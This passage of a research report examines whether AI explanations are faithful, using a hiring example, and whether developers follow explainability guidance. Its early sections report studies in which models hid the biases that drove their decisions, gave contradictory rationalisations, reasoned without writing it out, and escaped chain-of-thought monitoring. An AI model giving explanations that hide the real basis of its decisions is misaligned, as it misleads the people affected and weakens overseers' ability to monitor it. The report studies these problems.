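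How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So no single rate could apply to hiring, where nobody plants a hint and the influences are things like a name or a hobby.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, come much closer to Neil's case. They had seven models screen 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. Another language model read a sample of the CVs and suggested factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, software wrote two versions of a CV, for example by changing "Neil" to "Neila". The researchers flagged a factor if it met two conditions:

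- It shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain.
- The models cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

The size of a shift is the difference between the two versions' interview rates. Suppose that out of 1,000 CVs, 19 get an interview only in the male version and 70 only in the female version. The other 911 get the same decision in both versions.

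effect of a male name = (19 − 70) / 1,000 = −0.051

Claude Sonnet 4 had an effect of this size for one way of signalling gender. In five of the seven models, female versions did better by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, and gender was mostly absent from the written reasoning. Five models also favoured candidates whose names or other details suggested they were Black, and QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic shift a "bias", whether or not it is fair, and speaking Spanish could be a good reason to interview someone for some jobs.

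In their loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the first case and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the second. Either explanation would look convincing to someone who read only that one.

The experiment is good evidence about a model's average behaviour but weak evidence about one candidate. Each version of a CV got only one response, so some flips were luck, and a third of the detected effects had confidence intervals that included zero. If the recruiter reran Neil's application 30 times under each name, an effect of five percentage points would mean only one or two extra interviews, too few to tell from chance. She would see a clear difference only if Neil were a borderline candidate for whom the name mattered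 much more than average.

All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to check by reading their chain of thought. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, even an accurate chain of thought will cover less of it.

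### Translating internal activity into text

Reading activations directly might get round this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure how well their autoencoder preserves information by comparing the rebuilt activations with the originals:

share explained = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activations / squared error of always guessing the average)

The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. This score measures how well they reconstruct their input, and training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true.

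The descriptions are readable and sometimes useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In another test, the team took a description that predicted a rhyme with "rabbit", changed it to "mouse", converted both versions back into activations and used the difference to steer the model. The rhyme changed only about half the time, but this is still evidence that the description captured something that affects the output.

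Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name confabulation as a key limitation. A description may get the theme right but the details wrong, such as by naming a king who doesn't appear in a text about his dynasty. In Neil's case, it might mention a forklift licence that isn't on his CV. The first copy of the model also samples its words at random, so a second run can give a different description. The team looks for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because these are more often true. A stability item for such tools could be how many neighbouring descriptions repeat a claim.

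Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* Their software looked for unexpected behaviour in language models, such as a coding mistake, and created 5 to 15 edited versions of the prompt to find the cause. It ran each version repeatedly to measure how often the behaviour occurred. The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and one edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes Claude could also use one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

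None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models, three families of predictor and many settings. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. For Neil, a tool might output "male name" and "refusal" without showing the recruiter whether the name had led to the refusal.

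This is consistent with the Russian example, because a tool can help people decide where to look even if it can't establish causes. In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, software agents with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause more often than agents without one. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that most of the behaviours they studied were simple, while Anthropic uses such tools on more sophisticated ones, often to find out what a model represented rather than what caused its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues still advise treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive only.

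Anthropic's assessment of December 2026 is similar. Lindsey writes that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The company runs monitors based on tools that do this in production, he writes, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An employer has even less reason to rely on them to justify a refusal.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success by training two Qwen models on the results of thousands of prompt edits, so that each learned to predict whether an edit would change its own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on planted hints, which the training had not included. The recruiter might therefore get a better answer from a model with this training by asking "Would you have interviewed him with a team of ten?" than by asking "Why did you refuse him?" She can also check the answer to the first question by changing the CV and running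 the model again.

### Guidance written for these systems

In 2025 Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi proposed an Explanatory Virtues Framework for mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to work out what a network's internal parts do. They draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science:

- The Bayesian tradition asks how probable an explanation is and how well it predicts the evidence.
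- The tradition of Thomas Kuhn looks for virtues such as accuracy, simplicity and scope.
- That of David Deutsch prefers explanations that are hard to vary without spoiling them.
- The nomological tradition appeals to general laws.

"He was not the right fit" does badly on Deutsch's test because the recruiter could say it about anyone, while "he has supervised only four people" is at least tied to Neil. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework favours compact proofs, which are short mathematical guarantees about how well a model performs. They argue for the framework but do not test whether researchers who use it produce better explanations. They also leave a clear definition of simplicity to future work, so one of the best-known virtues still has no criterion that researchers can apply.

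Meske and colleagues' ten design principles cover explanations that language models write for people at work. Under these principles, explanations should be grounded in the reader's professional knowledge, allow follow-up questions, adapt to the reader's skill and language, and show a little at a time. The nursing staff they interviewed wanted systems that "talk like a human being, not like a manual". The AI experts worried that a model's tendency to please users would lead it to embellish.

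Meske and colleagues separate five qualities that readers can easily confuse when an explanation is fluent. The table applies them to the claim that Neil has too little management experience.

| Quality | Question | Neil's case |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does it make sense to the reader? | Yes |
| Truthfulness | Is it factually correct? | Yes, if four people is too few for this job |
| Domain validity | Does it fit accepted professional knowledge? | Probably, since recruiters often ask for such experience |
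| Actionability | Does it support a responsible decision? | Partly, since the recruiter can check his CV |
| Fidelity | Does it match the basis it claims to have? | Unknown |

They also allow an explanation to leave out a minor factor to keep it simple, but never to include a reason that its basis doesn't support. If nobody can verify an explanation, the system should by default withhold it or mark it as unverified, and the checks should get stricter as the stakes rise. An employer that followed these rules would have to withhold most of the reasons its hiring model wrote or mark them as unverified.

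The principles fit best when one system decides and another explains. Fidelity then means agreement with the model that made the decision, and Meske and colleagues explicitly exclude the internal computation of the model that writes the text. In Neil's case the same model decides and explains, so the definition both includes and excludes its computation. The principles are also untested, since no users or outside experts have evaluated the mock-ups of nursing apps that Meske and colleagues use to illustrate them.

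Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, address the more practical problem that nobody can read thousands of generated explanations. They interviewed nine researchers and practitioners, five of them at large technology companies. Those five almost always had software judge open-ended text, because human ratings took too long. Opinions differed on what makes an explanation good, but five of the nine mentioned factual accuracy. The interviewees wanted to see how the scores were distributed, then look at examples, and to know where each score came from. "The most important issue is making sense of the score," one said. Three of the nine had never had to evaluate explanations directly and drew on similar work, such as judging translations.

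The resulting tool, ExCritique, covers models that answer questions about images. It shows three scores from 0 to 1 for each explanation, and lets people filter for unusual combinations and inspect the evidence. An equivalent for CVs might work like this:

- Visual fidelity is the share of an explanation's claims that the image supports. If Neil's CV supported three of four claims, the score would be 0.75.
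- Contrastiveness is how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with all the options. If it supported "refuse" at 0.6 and "interview" at 0.2, the score would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.
- Concept attribution is the share of relevant concepts that the explanation mentions. If it covered two of the job's five requirements, the score would be 0.40.

Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried both ExCritique and a spreadsheet-style display of the same kind of information. With ExCritique they identified more examples with potential problems and reported a better understanding of the explanations and the scores, although some preferred the simpler display for close reading. The virtues and the design principles have been tested less than this, but the study tested only the display. The three scores compare an explanation with the image and the answer, and Hossain and colleagues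 acknowledge that such agreement doesn't show how the model reached its decision. If the model had decided against Neil because of his name, a well-written paragraph about his small team could still score highly on all three.

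## Do developers follow the guidance, and do their explanations improve?

Developers may know about a guideline, use it, comply with it and produce explanations that help people, but none of these steps guarantees the next. The developer of our bank's refusal letter could read the ICO's guidance, choose explanation types from it and include every item on the ICO's list, and the applicant might still not know from the letter what counted most against her. Researchers have learned more about knowledge and use than about compliance or helpfulness, because they can ask developers what they know and use. They have to inspect finished explanations to study compliance, and have people read the explanations to find out whether they help.

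### Knowing about guidance and using it

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that awareness of topics such as fairness and explainability has grown. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not think these topics were relevant to their work. In more recent studies, even people with no special responsibility for them can say why they matter. Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

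Use of explanation tools has also grown. In studies before 2022, many participants had never heard of the toolkits that researchers showed them. Since 2023, studies have described companies that use interpretability toolkits such as IBM's AIX360, and developers who adapt SHAP and LIME to show the features their audience cares about. Some German companies now formally require explainability because of regulation, clients' demands and their own risk management.

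Many practitioners don't understand their interpretability tools well. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists trusted charts from these tools that they didn't fully understand, and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in a review of studies from 2023 to 2025, in which more than 120 papers report that practitioners lack the expertise or training for this kind of work, even when it is their job. Technical staff also struggle to present SHAP or LIME results to colleagues such as designers and compliance officers.

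Few of the 161 studies in the review could have measured whether guidance improves anything. Interviews were used in 106, and only two ran controlled experiments. Official bodies have also relied on opinions. The ICO's consultation, for example, asked people what they thought of its draft, but not how well anyone explained a decision with its help.

### What designers do with Google's guidebook

More than a dozen sets of guidelines advise companies on designing AI products. Microsoft's includes the instruction "make clear why the system did what it did". Google's People + AI Guidebook is longer and has a chapter on explainability and trust, along with design patterns, case studies and a workshop kit. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 people who had used Google's guidebook, from 23 product teams at 14 organisations.

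They mentioned the chapter on explainability and trust most. Many used the guidebook to teach themselves and their colleagues, or to win arguments. One product manager said that tying a recommendation to a principle made it stronger, because otherwise the discussion came down to personal taste. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines, using the guidebook as a benchmark.

One researcher's team objected to adding explanations only because they might not be a priority for the first release. The designers mocked up a few versions, tested them with users and won the argument. More often, teams discovered problems during testing or after launch, when changes are expensive. Teams also used "trust" for different problems, such as people not understanding what a product could do, people not believing that it worked, and biased results. An explanation might solve the first but would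 not correct a biased model.

Participants generally thought the guidebook had improved their products, but several found the improvement hard to measure. They relied on figures such as adoption, satisfaction and how many users completed a task. These are sensible measures of a product but weak measures of an explanation, because a false explanation could also raise them.

The study can't show how widely the guidebook is used, because Yildirim and colleagues recruited only people with experience of it, and 16 of the 31 worked at Google. Two of the researchers had helped develop industry guidelines of this kind, though they did not conduct the interviews. The team couldn't recruit any engineers or data scientists, who often choose the explanation technique.

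In *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) analysed 280 guidelines from industry and interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations. The guidelines are meant to put people first, but projects rarely began with users' needs. Designers usually had to shape a product around something the AI could already do.

Subramonyam and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how software teams divide their work. A designer normally specifies what the user will see and hands that to engineers, and neither needs to know the details of the other's job. Work on explanations is harder to divide this way. If a designer at our bank wants the letter to name one main reason, she has to know whether the explanation method gives the same main reason every time. In the more successful teams, designers and engineers shared rough technical details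 early and put off committing to a solution.

### How practitioners choose and check explanations

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which each respondent had used an explanation method. Many of the questions allowed several answers.

| Topic | Answer | People, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the explanations | Understand patterns in the data | 20 |
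| | Increase trust | 20 |
| | Debug the model | 18 |
| | Comply with regulations | 3 |
| Reason for choosing the method | Easy to implement, or well documented | 18 |
| | Popular | 16 |
| | Backed by rigorous research | 10 |
| How they checked the explanations | Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 |
| | Sanity checks | 13 |
| | Quantitative measures | 12 |
| | User study | 4 |
| | Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 |

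Only three people mentioned regulations, so official guidance was not a major motive for this group, though some were researchers with no regulator to satisfy. Only four had tested their explanations on users, about the same proportion as in the 617 machine-learning papers. The most common check was comparison with expert knowledge, which tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it accurately reflects how the model works.

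Even so, 26 of the 34 said that explanation methods had helped them significantly or moderately. At least 7 of these 26 did not know how to check whether their explanations were any good, since 15 of the 34 said they did not. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. They also note that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

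Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, found less satisfaction. They interviewed ten people in industry and five academics who worked on explaining software that processes text, such as tools for matching CVs to jobs. Eleven of the 15 said their current methods were not enough for their goals. Both results can be true because a method can help someone find a bug and still fall short of what they need to show a client.

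Experts interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues complained that there were no established guidelines or best practices, no agreed way to compare explanations, and no clear statement of what laws such as the EU's AI Act required of them. Explanations they understood could also be unclear to project partners and clients. Some wanted regulators to issue precise specifications for explainability, but the researchers couldn't tell from interviews whether developers would write better explanations if they had such specifications.

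### An experiment with an eye-screening device

Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*. They gave 194 graduate students a policy on explanations, had them explain a medical device, and examined what they wrote. The students were all taking a course that covered software engineering and machine learning. In the class in the first experiment, 63% had some data science experience from an internship, research or a job, and 51% had software engineering experience.

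The imaginary device screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. It uses a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender to rate the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses or trained volunteers would take the device to mobile clinics and patients' homes.

Each participant received a trained model and a set of images, and built web pages with two explanations. The global explanation was meant to resemble a product page or handbook. The individual explanation covered a single diagnosis and might be a printed handout. Participants also assessed in writing whether they had complied with the policy and reflected on what they had found difficult. The researchers designed the assignment to take about eight hours.

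Participants had already received 160 minutes of lectures on explainability and transparency, two readings and an 80-minute lab. The teaching briefly covered the needs of different audiences but mostly dealt with techniques such as LIME and Anchors.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 124 participants to six versions of a guidance policy, which differed in length and stated purpose.

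| Stated purpose | Short policy | Comprehensive policy |
|---|---|---|
| To enable effective collaboration between people and AI | 24 people | 17 people |
| To preserve the dignity of individuals | 26 people | 20 people |
| None | 17 people | 20 people |

The short policy, a single sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called for documentation in plain language, notice of who is responsible for the system, and "clear, timely, and accessible" explanations of outcomes. That wording is about as general as the AI Act's "clear and meaningful". The comprehensive policy added specific requirements, such as evidence of accuracy, a description of limitations and possible misuse, a justification for using personal data, and a way to report harm. It also required any text for untrained users to be at an eighth-grade reading level (age 13 or 14).

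### What the participants produced

The length of the policy made little difference, and stating its purpose had no recognisable influence, although Nahar and colleagues had hoped it would help participants decide what to include. Across all six groups, compliance varied far more by requirement than by policy.

| What the researchers looked for | Who had to provide it | Share of the 124 who did |
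|---|---|---|
| A general description of the system and the model's role | Everyone | 64.5% |
| An explanation of the individual result that at least a machine-learning expert could follow | Everyone | 68% |
| Explanations that are clear and accessible to people without technical training | Everyone | 2% |
| Some evidence of accuracy | Only those with the comprehensive policy | 82% |
| A discussion of limitations | Only those with the comprehensive policy | 31% |

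Participants rarely named who was responsible for the system, although every version of the policy included this and it takes only one line. They also rarely discussed misuse or the reasons for using personal data.

About 102 of the 124 participants (82%) provided evidence of accuracy, although only 57 had a policy that called for it. Even if all 57 complied, about 45 of the 67 people with the short policy must have provided this evidence without being asked. Nahar and colleagues suspect that participants' existing knowledge determined much of what they included. A high compliance rate can therefore be weak evidence of a policy's influence, because developers may be following the parts that match what they would have done anyway.

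The pages contained a lot of technical material. For example, 79% of them gave Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how well two sets of ratings agree beyond chance, and 59% included a confusion matrix, a table of the model's right and wrong answers for each rating. Nearly everyone (98%) explained the individual result by marking parts of the eye image, most often with Anchors, a method they had learned in the course. Many did not explain how to read the marked image.

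Participants had non-technical readers in mind. Four-fifths said their individual explanation was for medical professionals and 45% said it was for patients, and most named more than one audience. But only three participants produced descriptions that almost anyone could understand.

The researchers had expected a good individual explanation to say in plain language what the rating meant, that it might be wrong and how to decide what to do next, and little else. Developers could write one without SHAP or Anchors, as in this invented handout: "Your result is 3 out of 4. The device found signs of serious damage to your eye. It can make mistakes, so please see an eye doctor soon, even if your sight seems fine."

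### The reading-level requirement

The eighth-grade reading level was one of the few requirements that a participant could have tested in a minute. Free websites calculate a reading level from a piece of text. A common method is the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which gives an American school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

One participant described the highlighted parts of an eye image as "indicating features most significant for the model's decision". These eight words have 18 syllables, which gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × 2.25 − 15.59, or about 14 (university level). The score is rough for such a short text, but it would have alerted the participant to a problem with the wording.

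The researchers did not find any credible evidence of this kind. Thirty-one participants claimed to have evidence that their explanations were clear and accessible, and the researchers agreed with two of them. Most gave only their own opinion. One wrote that the language was "very plain and accessible" and that the text explained the confusion matrix, which a patient has no use for.

Passing the reading-grade test would not have been enough to make an explanation useful. "The red parts of the eye made the score go up" has a reading grade of about 0.5, easy enough for a six-year-old, but patients can't learn from it how serious their condition is or what to do about it. A reading score is a useful check for plain language, but it doesn't measure whether the content is worth reading.

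Participants overrated their compliance with other requirements too. The researchers disagreed with 71% of claims to have identified who was responsible, and with 32% of claims to have described how the system limits misuse. Students may claim more than professionals would because they want a good mark, but companies also have reasons to describe their own work favourably. These results give reason to be wary of any self-assessment list, such as the EU's ALTAI, that takes a developer's "yes" as evidence.

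### What changed with enforcement

In the second experiment, 70 participants faced stronger enforcement, with the threat of a sanction if they didn't comply. This time the researchers also specified that the handbook was for nurses and volunteers and the handout was for patients.

Formal compliance rose, but most explanations were still poorly suited to medical staff and patients. Nahar and colleagues describe four failings that recurred in both experiments.

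- Some explanations were technically flawed or hard to interpret. One participant printed SHAP values for only the top row of pixels in the image, as a list of numbers.
- Others were written for developers. They read like notes to a colleague who had done the same assignment. This was the most common failing.
- Some relied on medical jargon that patients were unlikely to know.
- Others ignored how people would use the device. Some handbooks had a table of patient groups for whom the model was less reliable, but no advice to nurses to take more care with those groups.

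Enforcing the guidance seems to have made participants less likely to neglect clinical use. More of them told nurses how good a photograph had to be, or told patients what to do next, which may be what a patient values most on the page. But the pages still had too much jargon and too much information.

Enforcement may not have caused all of the improvements. Participants who know that a handout is for patients are more likely to consider what a patient should do next, with or without a threat. The 70 also came from a different class, since the 124 already included all but two of the students in the first class. To separate the effects, the researchers would have had to tell every participant who the readers were and assign enforcement at random.

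Almost all participants said that writing clearly was hard, and many found the eighth-grade requirement frustrating. But they thought the task was to find simpler words for what they already wanted to say, and rarely considered that a patient might want to know something else. An earlier version of the study explains this with research on writing by Flower and Hayes, who found that people solve only the problems they set themselves. Participants who set out to explain the model in simple words will probably do that at best, and won't tell patients what they want to know about their eyes.

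### How far the results go

The best-supported finding is that this group could rarely explain the device to ordinary people. Only three of the 124 succeeded, so slightly more lenient judges would hardly have changed the conclusion. The finding also fits the problems that practitioners report in interviews and surveys.

The evidence on policy is weaker. Every participant had some policy, and all six versions of the guidance contained the same general sentence, so the first experiment compares short guidance with long guidance rather than guidance with no guidance. Some participants also compared policies with each other, which could have hidden a difference between groups. Almost everyone failed on clarity, so no policy could stand out on that measure.

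Nahar and colleagues judged for themselves whether the explanations looked suitable. They prepared by interviewing regulators, medical professionals and patients, and by attending diabetes conferences over two years. They acknowledge that this background may have made them more critical than ordinary users. No nurse or patient tried to use the explanations, so the experiments didn't test whether they worked.

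Even judging compliance took some interpretation. When the researchers repeated part of the coding with a language model and checked every disagreement, they corrected 92 of 868 labels (about one in nine). Errors at this rate could shift the figures for individual requirements by several percentage points, but they can't explain the gap between 68% and 2%.

Professional developers might do better or worse than these students. A team at a medical company would know more about the disease and could ask a nurse, while the students had no access to experts and weren't taught about the disease or how to communicate with patients. But the students had just studied explainability, which many working developers never have. They also had eight hours and a written policy, while a developer with a deadline might spend much less time on a handout.

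### Would training help?

Nahar and colleagues recommend training. These students' failure isn't evidence against it, because their course had taught them to use explanation tools, not to write for patients. In the earlier version of their study, Nahar and colleagues suggest that teachers give students different readers to write for, compare the results in class and have them revise their drafts. Students could invent detailed personas for a nurse and a patient, interview real nurses and patients, or test their drafts on someone. Medical schools already do something similar with "standardized patients", people who follow a script so that students can practise talking to patients.

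These ideas address the right problem, but the experiments did not test them. The closest evidence comes from the course, which had included a short discussion of *Hello AI*, a case study about what medical staff want to know about an AI tool. Most participants still wrote for people like themselves, so a brief warning about different audiences is evidently not enough. Many of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed also call for more training, and some describe people learning from mentors and colleagues at work. This shows that there is demand for training, but it doesn't show that training leads to better explanations.

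### Would examples help?

The evidence that practitioners use the guidance is strongest for examples. Nearly all the practitioners whom Yildirim and colleagues interviewed referred to the guidebook's design patterns and examples, and several said that these made its advice practical. Their main complaint was that the examples came from the wrong field. One designer wanted examples from medical imaging, not just from medicine in general. Another team drew four versions of the same screen for collecting users' feedback: one with no way to respond, one with no explanation, one with a generic explanation and one with a better explanation.

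Our bank could do the same with its letter by showing developers a list of SHAP values, a vague sentence about "credit history" and a clear statement about open loans side by side. A developer may learn more from this comparison than from the word "meaningful", but she might also copy the good version into a case where it doesn't fit. Yildirim and colleagues recorded what people found useful but didn't compare products designed with and without the examples.

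### Would it help to design checklists with their users?

Developers may ignore a checklist that doesn't fit their work, so several researchers recommend designing it with them. According to Deng and colleagues, a 2020 study by Madaio and colleagues found that fairness checklists were rarely part of practitioners' daily work. By 2024, Madaio's team was observing data scientists and product managers who rewrote the items and built them into their existing tools. The 11 product teams that based their own guidelines on Google's or others' did much the same.

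This is good evidence that people are more willing to use a checklist they can adapt. But it concerns fairness, not explanation, and using a checklist doesn't guarantee better work. Developers who adapt a checklist can remove the items they find hardest. The participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiments would probably have kept the item on accuracy, which most of them were happy to satisfy, and dropped the one on reading level. If our bank let its developers revise a checklist for refusal letters, it would do well to include some refused applicants in the discussion.

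### Would it help to involve designers?

Most engineers have not trained as writers or designers, so a company could give the job of explaining its AI system to someone who has. Deng and colleagues report several studies in which designers coordinated work on transparency, for example by turning users' reactions to a language model into changes that engineers could make. The hospital team that tried the process based on the XAI Question Bank also had designers, and its interviews led the team to correct the impractical advice in its first draft.

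These accounts come from teams that chose to work this way, and they don't include a comparison with similar teams that didn't. Designers also tend to join AI projects late, when they can change the wording of an explanation but not the information available from the model. And they may not know when an explanation method is unreliable. A designer could turn an unfaithful SHAP value into a clear sentence, which would make matters worse for the applicant. Involving designers is therefore more likely to help if they work with engineers from the start, as the more successful teams in Subramonyam and colleagues' interviews did.

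### Would more specific rules help?

The comprehensive policy in the first experiment did little good, even though it was fairly precise, which is what practitioners ask for. It mostly specified what to include. It required participants to describe the model in accessible language, but didn't cover how to find out what patients needed or whether they had understood. Nahar and colleagues recommend that policymakers also suggest methods, such as interviews, personas and controlled experiments, and make clear what counts as adequate evidence.

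The comprehensive policy required participants to provide evidence that their documentation was effective for its purpose, but they rarely recognised that a user study would be appropriate. Most pointed to a passage in their own text or asserted that it was clear. A rule that requires "evidence" can therefore have the same problem as one that requires "meaningful" explanations.

A more specific rule would name the test, such as our bank's proposed trial of its letter with fifty refused applicants. The developer couldn't satisfy that rule by rereading her own letter. But she could still ignore it, as participants ignored the rule about reading level, unless somebody asked to see the result.

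In medicine and aviation, regulators support their rules with inspectors, detailed guidance and an industry of consultants. Nahar and colleagues doubt that this system could extend to every ordinary product that uses machine learning, because it is slow and expensive. A small test with real readers would cost much less, but a company would still need someone with the authority to hold back a letter that failed the test.
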